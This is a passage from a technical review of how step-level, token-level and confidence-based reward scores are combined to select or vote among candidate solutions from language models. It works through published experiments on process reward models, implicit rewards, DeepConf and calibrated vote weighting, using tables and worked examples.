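| Geometric mean | geometric mean of (Rₜ + 1) ÷ 2 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| First-error position | position of the first negative step ÷ number of steps, or 1 if there is none | 41.7 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
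| Share of positive steps | number of positive steps ÷ number of steps | 41.4 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| Streak | higher for long unbroken runs of positive steps | 41.2 | 45.6 | 54.2 |
| Late-weighted mean | mean reward, with step t counting t times | 39.9 | 44.3 | 52.8 |

A single answer from each generator averaged 32.8%, 37.2% and 45.4%, and every rule improved on these averages by about 7 to 10 points. The geometric mean scored highest in all 15 combinations of generator and benchmark.

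However, the comparison favours the geometric mean. The three rules in the middle of the table use only the sign of each reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so the image check has no effect on these rules. They also produce many ties, since every candidate without a negative step gets the top score for first-error position and for the share of positive steps.

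On MathVista, the geometric mean beat the share of positive steps by the same 1.2 points with all three generators. Chance alone would normally make the gap vary more, so the result needs replication. The experiment doesn't include the minimum, the product, the last score or the plain mean, so it can't show whether the geometric mean is better than the usual rules.

The late-weighted mean did worst, even though it responds to the image check. It gives the first step of a five-step solution only a fifteenth of the total weight, so it will tend to miss a misreading of the figure at the start. Such an error may make the rest of the solution wrong, even if the later steps follow logically.

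### When a solution corrects its own mistake

A reasoning model may write dozens or hundreds of steps, try an approach, notice an error and start again. If the abandoned step has a low score, later steps can't raise the minimum, nor can they raise the product, because no factor exceeds 1. Longer traces give a model more opportunities for false starts, so this problem grows with length even if the PRM scores every step accurately.

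Suppose candidate D makes an error in step 3, corrects it in step 4 and reaches the right answer. Candidate E makes no obvious error but reaches the wrong answer, and the PRM gives every step in E a somewhat reduced score. The last row shows how a different PRM might score D.

| Candidate | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, scores recover after the correction | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
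| E | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D, scores stay low after the slip | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

If D's scores recover after the correction, the mean and the last score select D, while the minimum and the product select E (the product is 0.118 for E and 0.066 for D). If D's scores stay low, all four rules select E, so changing the rule helps only when the PRM scores D higher after the correction.

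Common training data give a PRM few examples of successful corrections to learn from. The judge that labelled VersaPRM's training data was instructed that a good step can correct an earlier mistake. But Zeng and colleagues discarded every step after the first bad one, so the data used to train the PRM contained no successful corrections.

The mean and the last score risk the opposite error. Suppose D had not corrected its mistake, and its later steps had followed logically from the wrong value. A PRM that judges each step only by whether it follows from the previous ones could give the same scores as in the first row. The mean and the last score would then select a wrong answer, which the minimum would correctly reject.

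Lee and colleagues tested reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. ORMs accepted these solutions more often than PRMs did. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs learned more thoroughly to treat every step after an error as wrong.

All the solutions in this test have right answers, so a reward model that approved everything would get a perfect F1. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that recognizes corrections from one that is lenient. Some of the solutions may not contain a correction, because a wrong step can leave the final answer unaffected. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs accepted far fewer of the altered solutions, so they had not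 relied on the final answer alone.

### Is length itself the problem?

On MMLU-Pro, both kinds of PRM lost more accuracy than the ORMs as solutions grew from one or two steps to 14 or more. Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary PRMs for short solutions with clean labels, and ORMs for solutions that are long or contain frequent corrections.

The comparison across subjects is less conclusive. The correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was 0.32 for the ORM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and −0.61 for the generative PRM. With 14 subjects, only the generative PRM's correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 level, which requires a magnitude of more than about 0.53.

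That result may also come from the training data rather than the way the model combines verdicts. Lee and colleagues kept a training critique only if its verdicts matched the existing labels. They kept 28% of critiques for the generative PRM, which had to match the step labels, and 51% for the generative ORM. The filter removed long solutions especially often, so the generative PRM trained on shorter solutions than those in the test.

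A looser filter kept 45.5% of the critiques and brought the lengths closer to those in the test, though a sizeable difference remained. Accuracy at N = 16 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama generator rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Either the missing long solutions matter little, or the looser filter didn't restore enough of them.

### The mean for long reasoning traces

Some systems for long traces and tool use have adopted rules that don't let one low score ruin a trace's overall score. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean step score to select among reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-8B. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the generator's internal activations at the end of each step and outputs probabilities for three classes, which are right, wrong and neutral (for unclear steps). The step score is the probability of "right".

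In training, every step in a trace is labeled by whether the final answer was right. A false start in a successful trace therefore counts as a positive example, and the scorer doesn't learn to penalize mistakes that the generator later corrects. This may be why taking the mean hurts accuracy less here than in the MMLU-Pro experiments, where the labels marked the first bad step.

Scores trained this way resemble value scores, because each one predicts whether the trace will succeed. If the predictions were exact, the last one would be enough, but when the scorer is small and noisy, averaging many predictions could cancel some of the errors. The neutral class may make this mean less reliable. In a successful trace, the training objective treats "right" and "neutral" as equally good, so a trace with many neutral steps can have a low mean even if the scorer detects no errors in it.

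With 32 candidates per problem, TrajSelector chose a correct answer on 137 of 260 competition problems, compared with 124 for majority voting and 127 for the best competing PRM. At least one candidate was correct on 168 problems. TrajSelector's gain over the other PRMs can't be attributed to the mean, because its inputs and training data also differ from theirs. Yu and colleagues tested different loss functions and base models, but their main experiments don't compare the mean with another aggregation rule.

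### A sum with a length penalty for tool use

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, score science solutions that search the web or run code. For a trajectory with T steps, the score is

r₁ + … + r_T − λT = (r₁ − λ) + … + (r_T − λ).

An extra step therefore raises the total exactly when its score is above λ. Without the penalty, the sum would usually favour the longest trajectory. With λ = 1, no step can raise the total, and the ranking is close to the product's ranking when all scores are near 1.

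The choice of λ can change which candidate wins. A trajectory with eight steps scored 0.6 each beats one with three steps scored 0.9 each by 2.4 to 1.8 when λ = 0.3, but loses by 1.2 to 0.8 when λ = 0.5. The main text of *Sci-PRM* doesn't give the value of λ it used.

Agents that use tools often correct their own mistakes, for example by reading an error message and fixing the code that crashed. In Sci-PRM's training data, a step gets the label 0 if its code fails or its search returns nothing, even if the next step repairs the problem. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the failed call 0, so the minimum and the product would be 0 for the whole trajectory, while the sum would fall by only λ.

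Scores for tool calls may also be less accurate. On a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from held-out trajectories, Sci-PRM's F1 was 0.56 for steps that call a tool and 0.83 for other steps. A trajectory's lowest score is therefore more likely to be a scoring error if it falls on a tool call, which is another reason not to rely on the minimum.

Selection with Sci-PRM beat a majority vote over eight candidates by 1.5 to 2.1 points on three benchmarks in biology and chemistry. As with TrajSelector, this gain is evidence for the whole system, not for its aggregation rule. The trajectories in the dataset average about five steps, so the results are also weak evidence about agent runs with hundreds of actions.

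### Limits set by a verdict on the final answer

Another way to allow for corrected mistakes would be to limit the step-based score using a separate verdict on the final answer. Suppose a favourable verdict guarantees a score of at least 0.6 and an unfavourable one caps it at 0.4. Under the minimum rule, correct verdicts would raise D's score from 0.10 to 0.6 and lower E's from 0.70 to 0.4, so D would be selected.

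With these limits, every candidate with a favourable verdict outranks every candidate without one. The step scores only rank candidates with the same verdict, so the method behaves largely like an ORM. Accurate step scores can't correct a wrong verdict.

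## Selection with per-token rewards and confidence

Some scorers rate every token instead of every step. A ten-step solution may have 500 tokens, and a long reasoning trace can have 20,000, so rules that work for step scores can fail. The product of 5,000 scores of 0.999 is 0.007, although no single token looks doubtful. The minimum depends on one token, whose low score may reflect an unusual word instead of a mistake. Most token-level methods therefore add the scores or average them over long stretches of text.

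A single token's score also carries very little information, as Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026). They cut off solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each point and had the model finish the solution from each one. Across 2,500 continuations, the change in a reward model's score from that token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the final answer was right. The size of the score accumulated up to that point predicted the outcome better, with an AUROC of 0.64. The test used only one completion per token, so even an accurate token score would have shown a weak correlation. Still, a useful aggregation rule has to combine weak signals from many tokens without mostly measuring the solution's length.

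Token scores are either learned rewards, which come from a model trained on right and wrong solutions, or confidence scores, which come from the probabilities the generator assigned while writing. Confidence scores need no training.

### Implicit rewards

An implicit reward compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. One is a reference model, and the other is usually a copy of it after further training. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token's reward is β × log 2, or about 0.69β, where the constant β sets the scale. The reward is 0 if both models give the token the same probability, and negative if the trained model gives it a lower probability than the reference does.

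A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the token rewards:

β × log(π(y | x) ÷ πref(y | x)) = r₁ + … + r_T,

where x is the problem, y is a response of T tokens, π is the trained model and πref is the reference.

The link to rewards comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximizes the average reward R minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The best possible model is then

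π(y | x) = πref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) ÷ πref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every candidate answer to a problem, so with a perfectly trained model, the sum of the token rewards ranks the candidates exactly as the true reward does. Sums from different problems aren't comparable, because Z(x) varies between problems.

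Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They trained the log ratio to predict whether the final answer is right, using 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ + … + r_T))) as the predicted probability. The running total after any token is then a value score, which gives step scores without step labels.

The running total after the last token is the sum of all the token rewards, so the sum and last-score rules are identical here. Unlike a sum of step scores between 0 and 1, this sum can decrease as tokens are added, because token rewards can be negative.

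Training constrains only the total reward, but a rule such as the minimum depends on how that total is divided among steps. Step rewards of (1, 1, 1) and (4, −2, 1) have the same total and the same training loss, but their minimums are 1 and −2. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes implicit rewards unreliable for judging single steps, though they may still rank complete responses well. In the Qwen team's comparison, however, the minimum was the best rule for both EurusPRMs, which use implicit rewards, so the division isn't meaningless in practice.

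### How the sum changes with length

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that the sum of implicit rewards tends to grow with the length of the solution. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to sample 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The reference was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the model that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained from. In all 32 solutions, the running total tended to rise with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so choosing the highest total can favour wrong answers.

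A single problem is little evidence, but the rise has a general cause. When the trained model writes the solution itself, the expected value of log(π ÷ πref) for the next token is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The total reward therefore rises on average, whether or not the solution is going well. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, a 2,000-token solution has a total reward of 20β and an 8,000-token one has 80β.

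If the reference model writes the candidates, the expected value for the next token is instead zero or negative, and longer solutions tend to get lower totals. The same formula can therefore favour long solutions in one experiment and short ones in another, depending on which model wrote the candidates.

The example also doesn't show how biased an implicit PRM is after training on right and wrong solutions. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained to solve problems, without any requirement that the log ratio predict correctness. Yuan, Li and colleagues train the log ratio to predict correctness for both short and long solutions, which should counteract at least part of the trend.

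### Replacing the sum with one token

Yang and colleagues avoid the sum by using a single prediction made after the solution ends. They pick a special token that the model never normally writes and train the model to express its verdict through that token's probability. The score is

β × (log π(z | x, y) − c),

where z is the special token and c is the average log probability that the reference model gives it. Training pushes the score towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

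In the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, β was 0.1 and c was −23. A correct solution should therefore raise the token's probability from e^(−23) to e^(−13), about 2 in a million. That is a large relative change, but the model still almost never writes the token, so the verdict barely affects its answers.

The formula is the earlier one applied to a one-token verdict, with log Z set to zero. This approximation requires the product of the token's reference probability and e^(1 ÷ β) to be small. The product is e^(−13) for the unused token, but it could be about 2.7 for an ordinary word such as "Yes", whose reference probability can be near e^(−9), and the approximation would then fail. Because log Z drops out, scores for different problems should be on the same scale, and Yang and colleagues use 0.5 as the cutoff for judging any solution correct.

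For a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, this cutoff separated the model's own right and wrong solutions with an average F1 of 79.6 across five mathematics benchmarks. On the same solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 77.4 and a reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0. Using the scores as vote weights also improved on majority voting. The scores worked less well outside mathematics, where the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped more.

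These results show that one well-trained prediction can match much larger scorers. The experiments never select answers by the summed implicit reward, so they don't measure how much the length bias lowers accuracy.

### Whole prefixes, single steps and averages

A step's implicit reward can cover either the whole solution so far or only the tokens in that step. Suppose three steps have rewards of 2, 2 and −1. The running total after the third step is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, while the third step alone corresponds to 0.27. The two good steps keep the running total high even though the third step is bad.

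Gao and colleagues compared both versions on ProcessBench, using three reward models built on Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows the average F1 for finding the first error.

| Reward model | Whole prefix | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM, trained on single solutions | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM, their own method | 32.1 | 39.1 |

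Scoring only the current step worked better for all three, but that result is for error detection. For selection, the whole-prefix total at the end of a response already includes every token. Separate step rewards would still need an aggregation rule, and the comparison doesn't test any such rules.

IPVRM removes the length trend by averaging. Its score after t tokens is (r₁ + … + rₜ) ÷ t, and training applies the final right-or-wrong label to this average at every token, not just the last one. Training pushes the average above 5 in successful solutions and below −5 in unsuccessful ones. The score therefore estimates eventual success rather than the correctness of each step, as in TrajSelector.

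The next table shows best-of-N accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500 and Minerva Math and over pools of 4, 16 and 64 responses. It adds Q-RM, a token-level reward model that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. Q-RM learns from pairs of responses but doesn't compute its scores from a log ratio.

| Base model | DPO-RM | Implicit PRM | IPVRM | Q-RM |
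|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

IPVRM usually beat the two other implicit models, but its lead was clear only with the smallest Qwen model. With that model, IPVRM's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42.0% at N = 4 to 47.6% at N = 64, while Implicit PRM's went from 39.6% to 38.6%. The nine-point gap at N = 64 is well beyond chance for 500 problems. With Qwen3-8B, Implicit PRM was a point ahead at N = 64. IPVRM also differs from Implicit PRM in its training labels, margin and value of β, so these results can't isolate the effect of averaging.

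Another experiment varied how much weight IPVRM's training gave to early and late tokens. With the small Qwen model, giving more weight to later tokens raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 46.5%, while giving more weight to early tokens lowered it to 43.1%. Early weighting was better for error detection, with an F1 of 40.1 compared with 37.2 for late weighting. The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern on both tasks. The best-of-N result fits the theory for value scores, in which the latest estimate is the most useful for judging a finished solution.

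### Measuring the generator's confidence

Confidence methods measure how strongly the generator favoured a few tokens over the alternatives at each point. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed one such measure, self-certainty, for best-of-N selection. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution, in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and the model's prediction P, averaged over the response. For one token it equals

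−(log P(1) + … + log P(V)) ÷ V − log V.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a close relative that covers only the k likeliest tokens and omits the constant:

C = −(log P(1) + … + log P(k)) ÷ k.

A high C means high confidence, despite the minus sign. For k = 2, C is 0.69 if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, and 2.31 if they have 0.99 and 0.01, because the second token is so unlikely. C therefore depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the alternatives.

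The method, DeepConf, summarizes these values in four main ways. The lowest-group and bottom-10% summaries use overlapping windows of consecutive tokens, called groups, because a window average is less noisy than a single token's value.

| Summary | How it scores a trace | Similar rule for step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean over all tokens | Mean |
| Lowest-group confidence | lowest average of any group | Minimum |
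| Bottom-10% confidence | mean of the lowest tenth of group averages | Between the minimum and the mean |
| Tail confidence | mean over the last 2,048 tokens | Last |

Suppose a 20,000-token trace has a confidence of 12 everywhere except for 1,000 consecutive tokens in the middle, where it is 8. The average is 11.8, so the dip barely changes it. The lowest group confidence is 8 with a 1,000-token window and about 10 with a 2,048-token window. Tail confidence is 12 because the dip ends before the tail begins.

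### DeepConf's comparison

Fu and colleagues tested these summaries on 23 combinations of five models and five benchmarks. Four benchmarks are mathematics competitions, and the fifth, GPQA-Diamond, has graduate-level science questions. For each problem they drew 512 traces from a stored pool of 4,096 and repeated this 64 times.

The test uses confidence either to weight the votes of all 512 traces or to limit the vote to the most confident 10%, about 51 traces. It doesn't pick the single most confident trace. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Majority voting scored 83.0.

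| Summary | All traces vote | Top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Average | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Bottom 10% of groups | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Lowest group, 512 tokens | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Lowest group, 1,024 tokens | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Lowest group, 2,048 tokens | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 83.1 | 84.6 |

Weighting alone hardly helped, probably because the weights are so similar. A trace with a confidence of 12 gets almost the same weight as one with 11.8. Nearly all of the gain came from filtering, which uses the order of the scores instead of their size.

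The start of a trace was useless for filtering, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that information about correctness is concentrated near the end. Longer windows improved the lowest-group rule by 0.9 points, perhaps because short windows more often pick out a harmless stretch of unusual text. Measuring the tail as a share of the trace instead of a fixed number of tokens made almost no difference.

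The evidence that tail confidence beats average confidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With the 2,048-token tail, tail confidence leads by 0.5 points, but it was better in only 11 combinations, while average confidence was better in nine. Most of the lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B on the HMMT competition, where tail confidence scored 88.9% and average confidence 80.3%. Without that combination, the lead shrinks to 0.1 points. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and drawing the traces repeatedly doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems.

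In that combination, majority voting reached 92.9%, so both filters lowered accuracy. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model being confident in wrong answers. Across the 20 competition combinations, filtering by the lowest group raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in eight. A vote among 51 traces can still outweigh a few confident mistakes, but best-of-N selection returns only the top-scoring trace, so one confident mistake can make its answer wrong.

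### Picking the single most confident answer

In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) used the four DeepConf summaries to pick one of 16 candidates on mathematics and programming problems. All four did about as well as a random pick, and none was consistently best. Replacing the token measure with the median or variance of the log probabilities, the gap between the top two tokens, or the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) didn't help either.

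The summaries may be similar partly because some answers are short. The test used groups of 1,024 tokens and a tail of 2,048. An answer under 1,024 tokens fits entirely within the tail and doesn't fill even one group, so its summaries can't differ much.

The next table compares the best confidence summary in each setting with two learned scorers. The figures are plain averages over eight model-benchmark pairs for programming and six for mathematics.

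| Method | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best confidence summary | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B | 66.5% | 73.8% |
| SCATR | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| At least one candidate is right | 86.6% | 85.1% |

The confidence summaries look about as good as the PRM here, since confidence was ahead in seven of the 14 combinations and the PRM in the other seven. The comparison favors confidence, though, because it uses the summary that did best in each setting, which nobody could know in advance.

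The SCATR method scores a solution by passing the generator's internal activations at the last token to a small network, rather than by aggregating token scores. The network is trained on a few hundred to a thousand problems with known outcomes. The method beat the best confidence summary in 12 of the 14 combinations. Like the last-token score in *LaSeR*, it relies on the generator's state after the whole solution. That state may therefore contain useful information that token probabilities don't capture.

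### Agent tasks and the position of uncertainty

Confidence rules did worse than a random pick on agent tasks. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2026) used them to pick one of 64 trajectories, or one of 32 for programming. The agent benchmark, τ²-Bench, requires planning and tool use over many turns. The table shows the average gain or loss over a random pick, in percentage points. It covers five models with 14 to 120 billion parameters.

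| Rule | Mathematics, programming and logic | Better than random in | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | +0.9 | 14 of 25 | −3.2 |
| Tail confidence | +2.1 | 13 of 25 | −4.4 |
| Lowest window | +2.4 | 19 of 25 | −3.8 |
| Lowest entropy centroid | +5.0 | 25 of 25 | +6.8 |

The lowest window was the most dependable of the three confidence rules on mathematics, programming and logic problems. In DeepConf's comparison, however, the tail was slightly ahead. This disagreement is another reason not to treat either rule as the better one.

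On agent tasks, selecting by tail confidence or by lowest-window confidence did worse than picking at random for all five models and for three larger ones tested separately. In the worst case, MiniMax-M2.5, a random trajectory succeeded 66.1% of the time and the one with the highest tail confidence 32.0%. An uninformative rule would match the random pick on average, so the most confident trajectories must have succeeded less often than the rest.

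Zhao and colleagues argue that low confidence can reflect useful exploration, which these rules penalize wherever it occurs. The rules may also favor repetitive responses, because a model stuck in a loop can predict its next words with high confidence.

Their alternative depends on when the model was uncertain. An uncertain phase begins at a token whose entropy is among the top 1% and ends after two consecutive tokens in the bottom 80%. The entropy centroid is the average position of these phases, weighted by their lengths and divided by the length of the trajectory. If a 10,000-token trajectory has a 200-token phase centred on token 1,000 and a 100-token phase centred on token 7,000, its centroid is

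(200 × 1,000 + 100 × 7,000) ÷ (300 × 10,000) = 0.30.

The method selects the candidate with the lowest centroid, meaning one that explored early and then proceeded confidently. In an example with 64 responses to one question, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct responses and 0.55 for incorrect ones. Dividing by length keeps long trajectories from scoring higher just because they are long.

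The centroid beat a random pick in all 30 combinations of these five models and six benchmarks. Before selecting, the method discards candidates with unusual centroids, which can remove looping or broken-off trajectories, so part of its lead over the confidence rules may come from that filter. Some of the largest gains were on AIME 2025, where four of the five models gained 11 to 15 points, but that is only three or four of the 30 problems.

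## Combining step scores with voting

When candidates end in a short answer, such as a number, weighted voting can replace best-of-N selection. The step rule still combines the scores within each candidate, and voting then combines the resulting scores across candidates with the same answer.

### Two problems with opposite results

The table shows two invented problems with four candidates each. In both, all the wrong candidates give the same answer.

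| Problem | Scores of right candidates | Scores of wrong candidates | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 (total 1.95) | 0.85 | wrong | right |
| Counting | 0.95 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 (total 1.05) | right | wrong |

In the geometry problem, the PRM overrates one wrong solution, but three correct solutions outvote it. In the counting problem, three candidates contain the same mistake. The PRM gives them low scores, but those scores add up to more than 0.95.

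Because votes depend on the size of the scores, changing the step rule can change the vote even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose every solution to the counting problem has five steps, and the products of the step scores are 0.95 for the right candidate and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 for the wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote by 0.95 to 0.90 with the product, but loses by 0.99 to 2.35 with the geometric mean. Best-of-N selects the right candidate under both rules.

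The geometric mean moves the scores closer together, so the result resembles a majority vote. The product spreads them out, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues choosing it for voting.

### The minimum and the last score under both methods

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested two step rules with both methods. They reduced the noise in Monte Carlo labels and trained two PRMs on them, SCAN-Base with 101,000 solutions and SCAN-Pro with 197,000. Each PRM scored eight candidates per problem, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a plain average in the last column.

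| PRM | Step rule | Method | GSM8K | MATH | College Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base | Minimum | Best-of-8 | 97.1 | 86.9 | 47.8 | 44.4 | 69.1 |
| SCAN-Base | Minimum | Weighted vote | 96.9 | 87.5 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 69.3 |
| SCAN-Base | Last | Best-of-8 | 96.8 | 86.8 | 48.1 | 45.3 | 69.3 |
| SCAN-Base | Last | Weighted vote | 96.8 | 87.4 | 47.6 | 45.3 | 69.3 |
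| SCAN-Pro | Minimum | Best-of-8 | 97.1 | 87.3 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 70.1 |
| SCAN-Pro | Minimum | Weighted vote | 97.2 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 69.9 |
| SCAN-Pro | Last | Best-of-8 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 68.8 |
| SCAN-Pro | Last | Weighted vote | 96.7 | 87.3 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 69.3 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that voting works better, but the evidence is weak. They report an average of 70.2% for SCAN-Pro with minimum step scores and voting, but the four benchmark scores average 69.9%, slightly below best-of-8. Voting helped on MATH in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, while its effect on OlympiadBench ranged from −1.0 to +1.3 points. Majority voting without a PRM averaged 68.7%, so none of the combinations improved on it by much.

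With SCAN-Pro, the minimum beat the last score by 1.3 points in direct selection but only 0.6 in voting. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimum, last and average scores on MATH-500. There too, voting narrowed the gap between step rules for Skywork-PRM-7B, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did about equally well with or without voting. This narrowing makes sense because the number of candidates that reach each answer doesn't depend on the step rule.

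### How much each vote should count

Majority voting sometimes beats best-of-N selection with a PRM because best-of-N ignores how often the generator reaches each answer, so a single overrated candidate can decide the result. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimal vote weights for combining answer frequency with PRM scores.

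Suppose the candidates give m different answers, all equally plausible beforehand. Kuang and colleagues assume that the candidates are independent, and that each is right with probability q and gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − q) ÷ (m − 1). Let g₁(s) be the probability density of score s among right candidates and g₀(s) its density among wrong ones.

If answer a is right, each candidate that gives it contributes a factor of q × g₁(s) to the probability of the observed data. Every other candidate contributes (1 − q) ÷ (m − 1) × g₀(s). Now divide by the product that would result if all the candidates were wrong. This divisor is the same for every answer, and it cancels the factors of all candidates that didn't give a. Taking logarithms leaves a sum over the votes for a, in which each vote has the weight

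w = log(g₁(s) ÷ g₀(s)) + log(q × (m − 1) ÷ (1 − q)).

If the scores carry no information, g₁ equals g₀ and all the weights are the same, which gives majority voting as long as q is above 1 ÷ m. For q = 0.4 and m = 4, the second term is 0.69. A score four times as common among right candidates as among wrong ones then has a weight of 2.08. A score four times as common among wrong candidates as among right ones has a weight of −0.69, so a candidate with that score lowers the total for its own answer.

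The formula is simpler in terms of c, the chance that a candidate is right given its score:

w = log(c ÷ (1 − c)) + log(m − 1).

With two possible answers, the second term is zero, which leaves the standard log-odds weight for independent voters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this weight to combine different language models. Under log-odds weighting, one candidate with a 99% chance of being right outweighs eleven with a 60% chance. In a plain weighted vote, two of the 60% candidates would outweigh the 99% one. If the scores in the invented problems are accurate probabilities, log-odds weights select the right answer in both, by 1.87 to 1.73 in geometry and 2.94 to −1.87 in counting.

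Ideal weights would also remove some of the differences between step rules. Applying the same increasing transformation to every score doesn't change the ratio g₁ ÷ g₀, so the product and the geometric mean would give identical votes if all candidates had the same number of steps. Kuang and colleagues don't name the step rule behind their PRM scores, so their experiments can't show how much the choice matters in practice.

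The weakest assumption is that the candidates are independent. Candidates from one generator often repeat the same mistake, and three that do so are much weaker evidence for their answer than three independent solutions would be. The formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely.

### Calibrating the weights

The ideal weights depend on quantities that nobody knows for a new problem. Kuang and colleagues therefore estimate a weighting function from problems with known answers, in one of three ways:

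- **Density estimate:** fit smooth curves for g₁ and g₀, and estimate q from the candidates' scores.
- **Linear weight:** s − b.
- **Log-odds weight:** log(s ÷ (1 − s)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b)).

For the last two, they choose the b that gives the highest accuracy on the calibration problems. A candidate that scores below b counts against its answer. With linear weights, an answer's total is the sum of its scores minus b times its number of votes, so b = 0 gives the plain weighted vote and a very negative b gives nearly a majority vote.

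The experiments covered five generators and seven PRMs. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH with 32 candidates per problem, averaged over the generators, for the five PRMs with detailed results.

| PRM | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Plain weighted vote | Log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
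| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Majority voting doesn't use a PRM, so its different result in the Skywork row means that some of the candidates or problems there differed from those in the other rows. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

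The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 4.4 points below majority voting when it was used to select a single candidate, but slightly above it when it was used only to weight votes. With the Qwen and Skywork PRMs, best-of-32 beat the plain weighted vote. Calibrated voting was the best method for all five PRMs.

Most of the gain from calibration came from two DeepSeek generators. Excluding results from the PRM trained on PRM800K, log-odds weights improved on plain weights by 3.5 to 6.1 points for those generators and by −0.1 to +1.7 points for the other three. The DeepSeek candidates may often have included many low-scoring votes for the same wrong answer, as in the counting problem.

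These problems also come from the MATH training set, which some of the PRMs had probably seen. On 300 problems from MATH-500, with 112 candidates each, calibration changed the five averages by −0.1 to +2.4 points. With three of the five PRMs, best-of-112 did worse than majority voting.

Calibration also improved accuracy outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro questions scored by VersaPRM, log-odds voting reached 58.8%, compared with 57.7% for plain weighted voting and 57.0% for best-of-16. When the calibration questions came from a different subject than the test questions, log-odds voting's lead over plain weighted voting fell to 0.6 points.

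Kuang and colleagues argue that negative weights are necessary because the best b was above zero for every generator. Only the linear rule tests this, because its search allowed b to range from −1 to 1. The log-odds rule allows only values between 0 and 1, so b couldn't have been negative.

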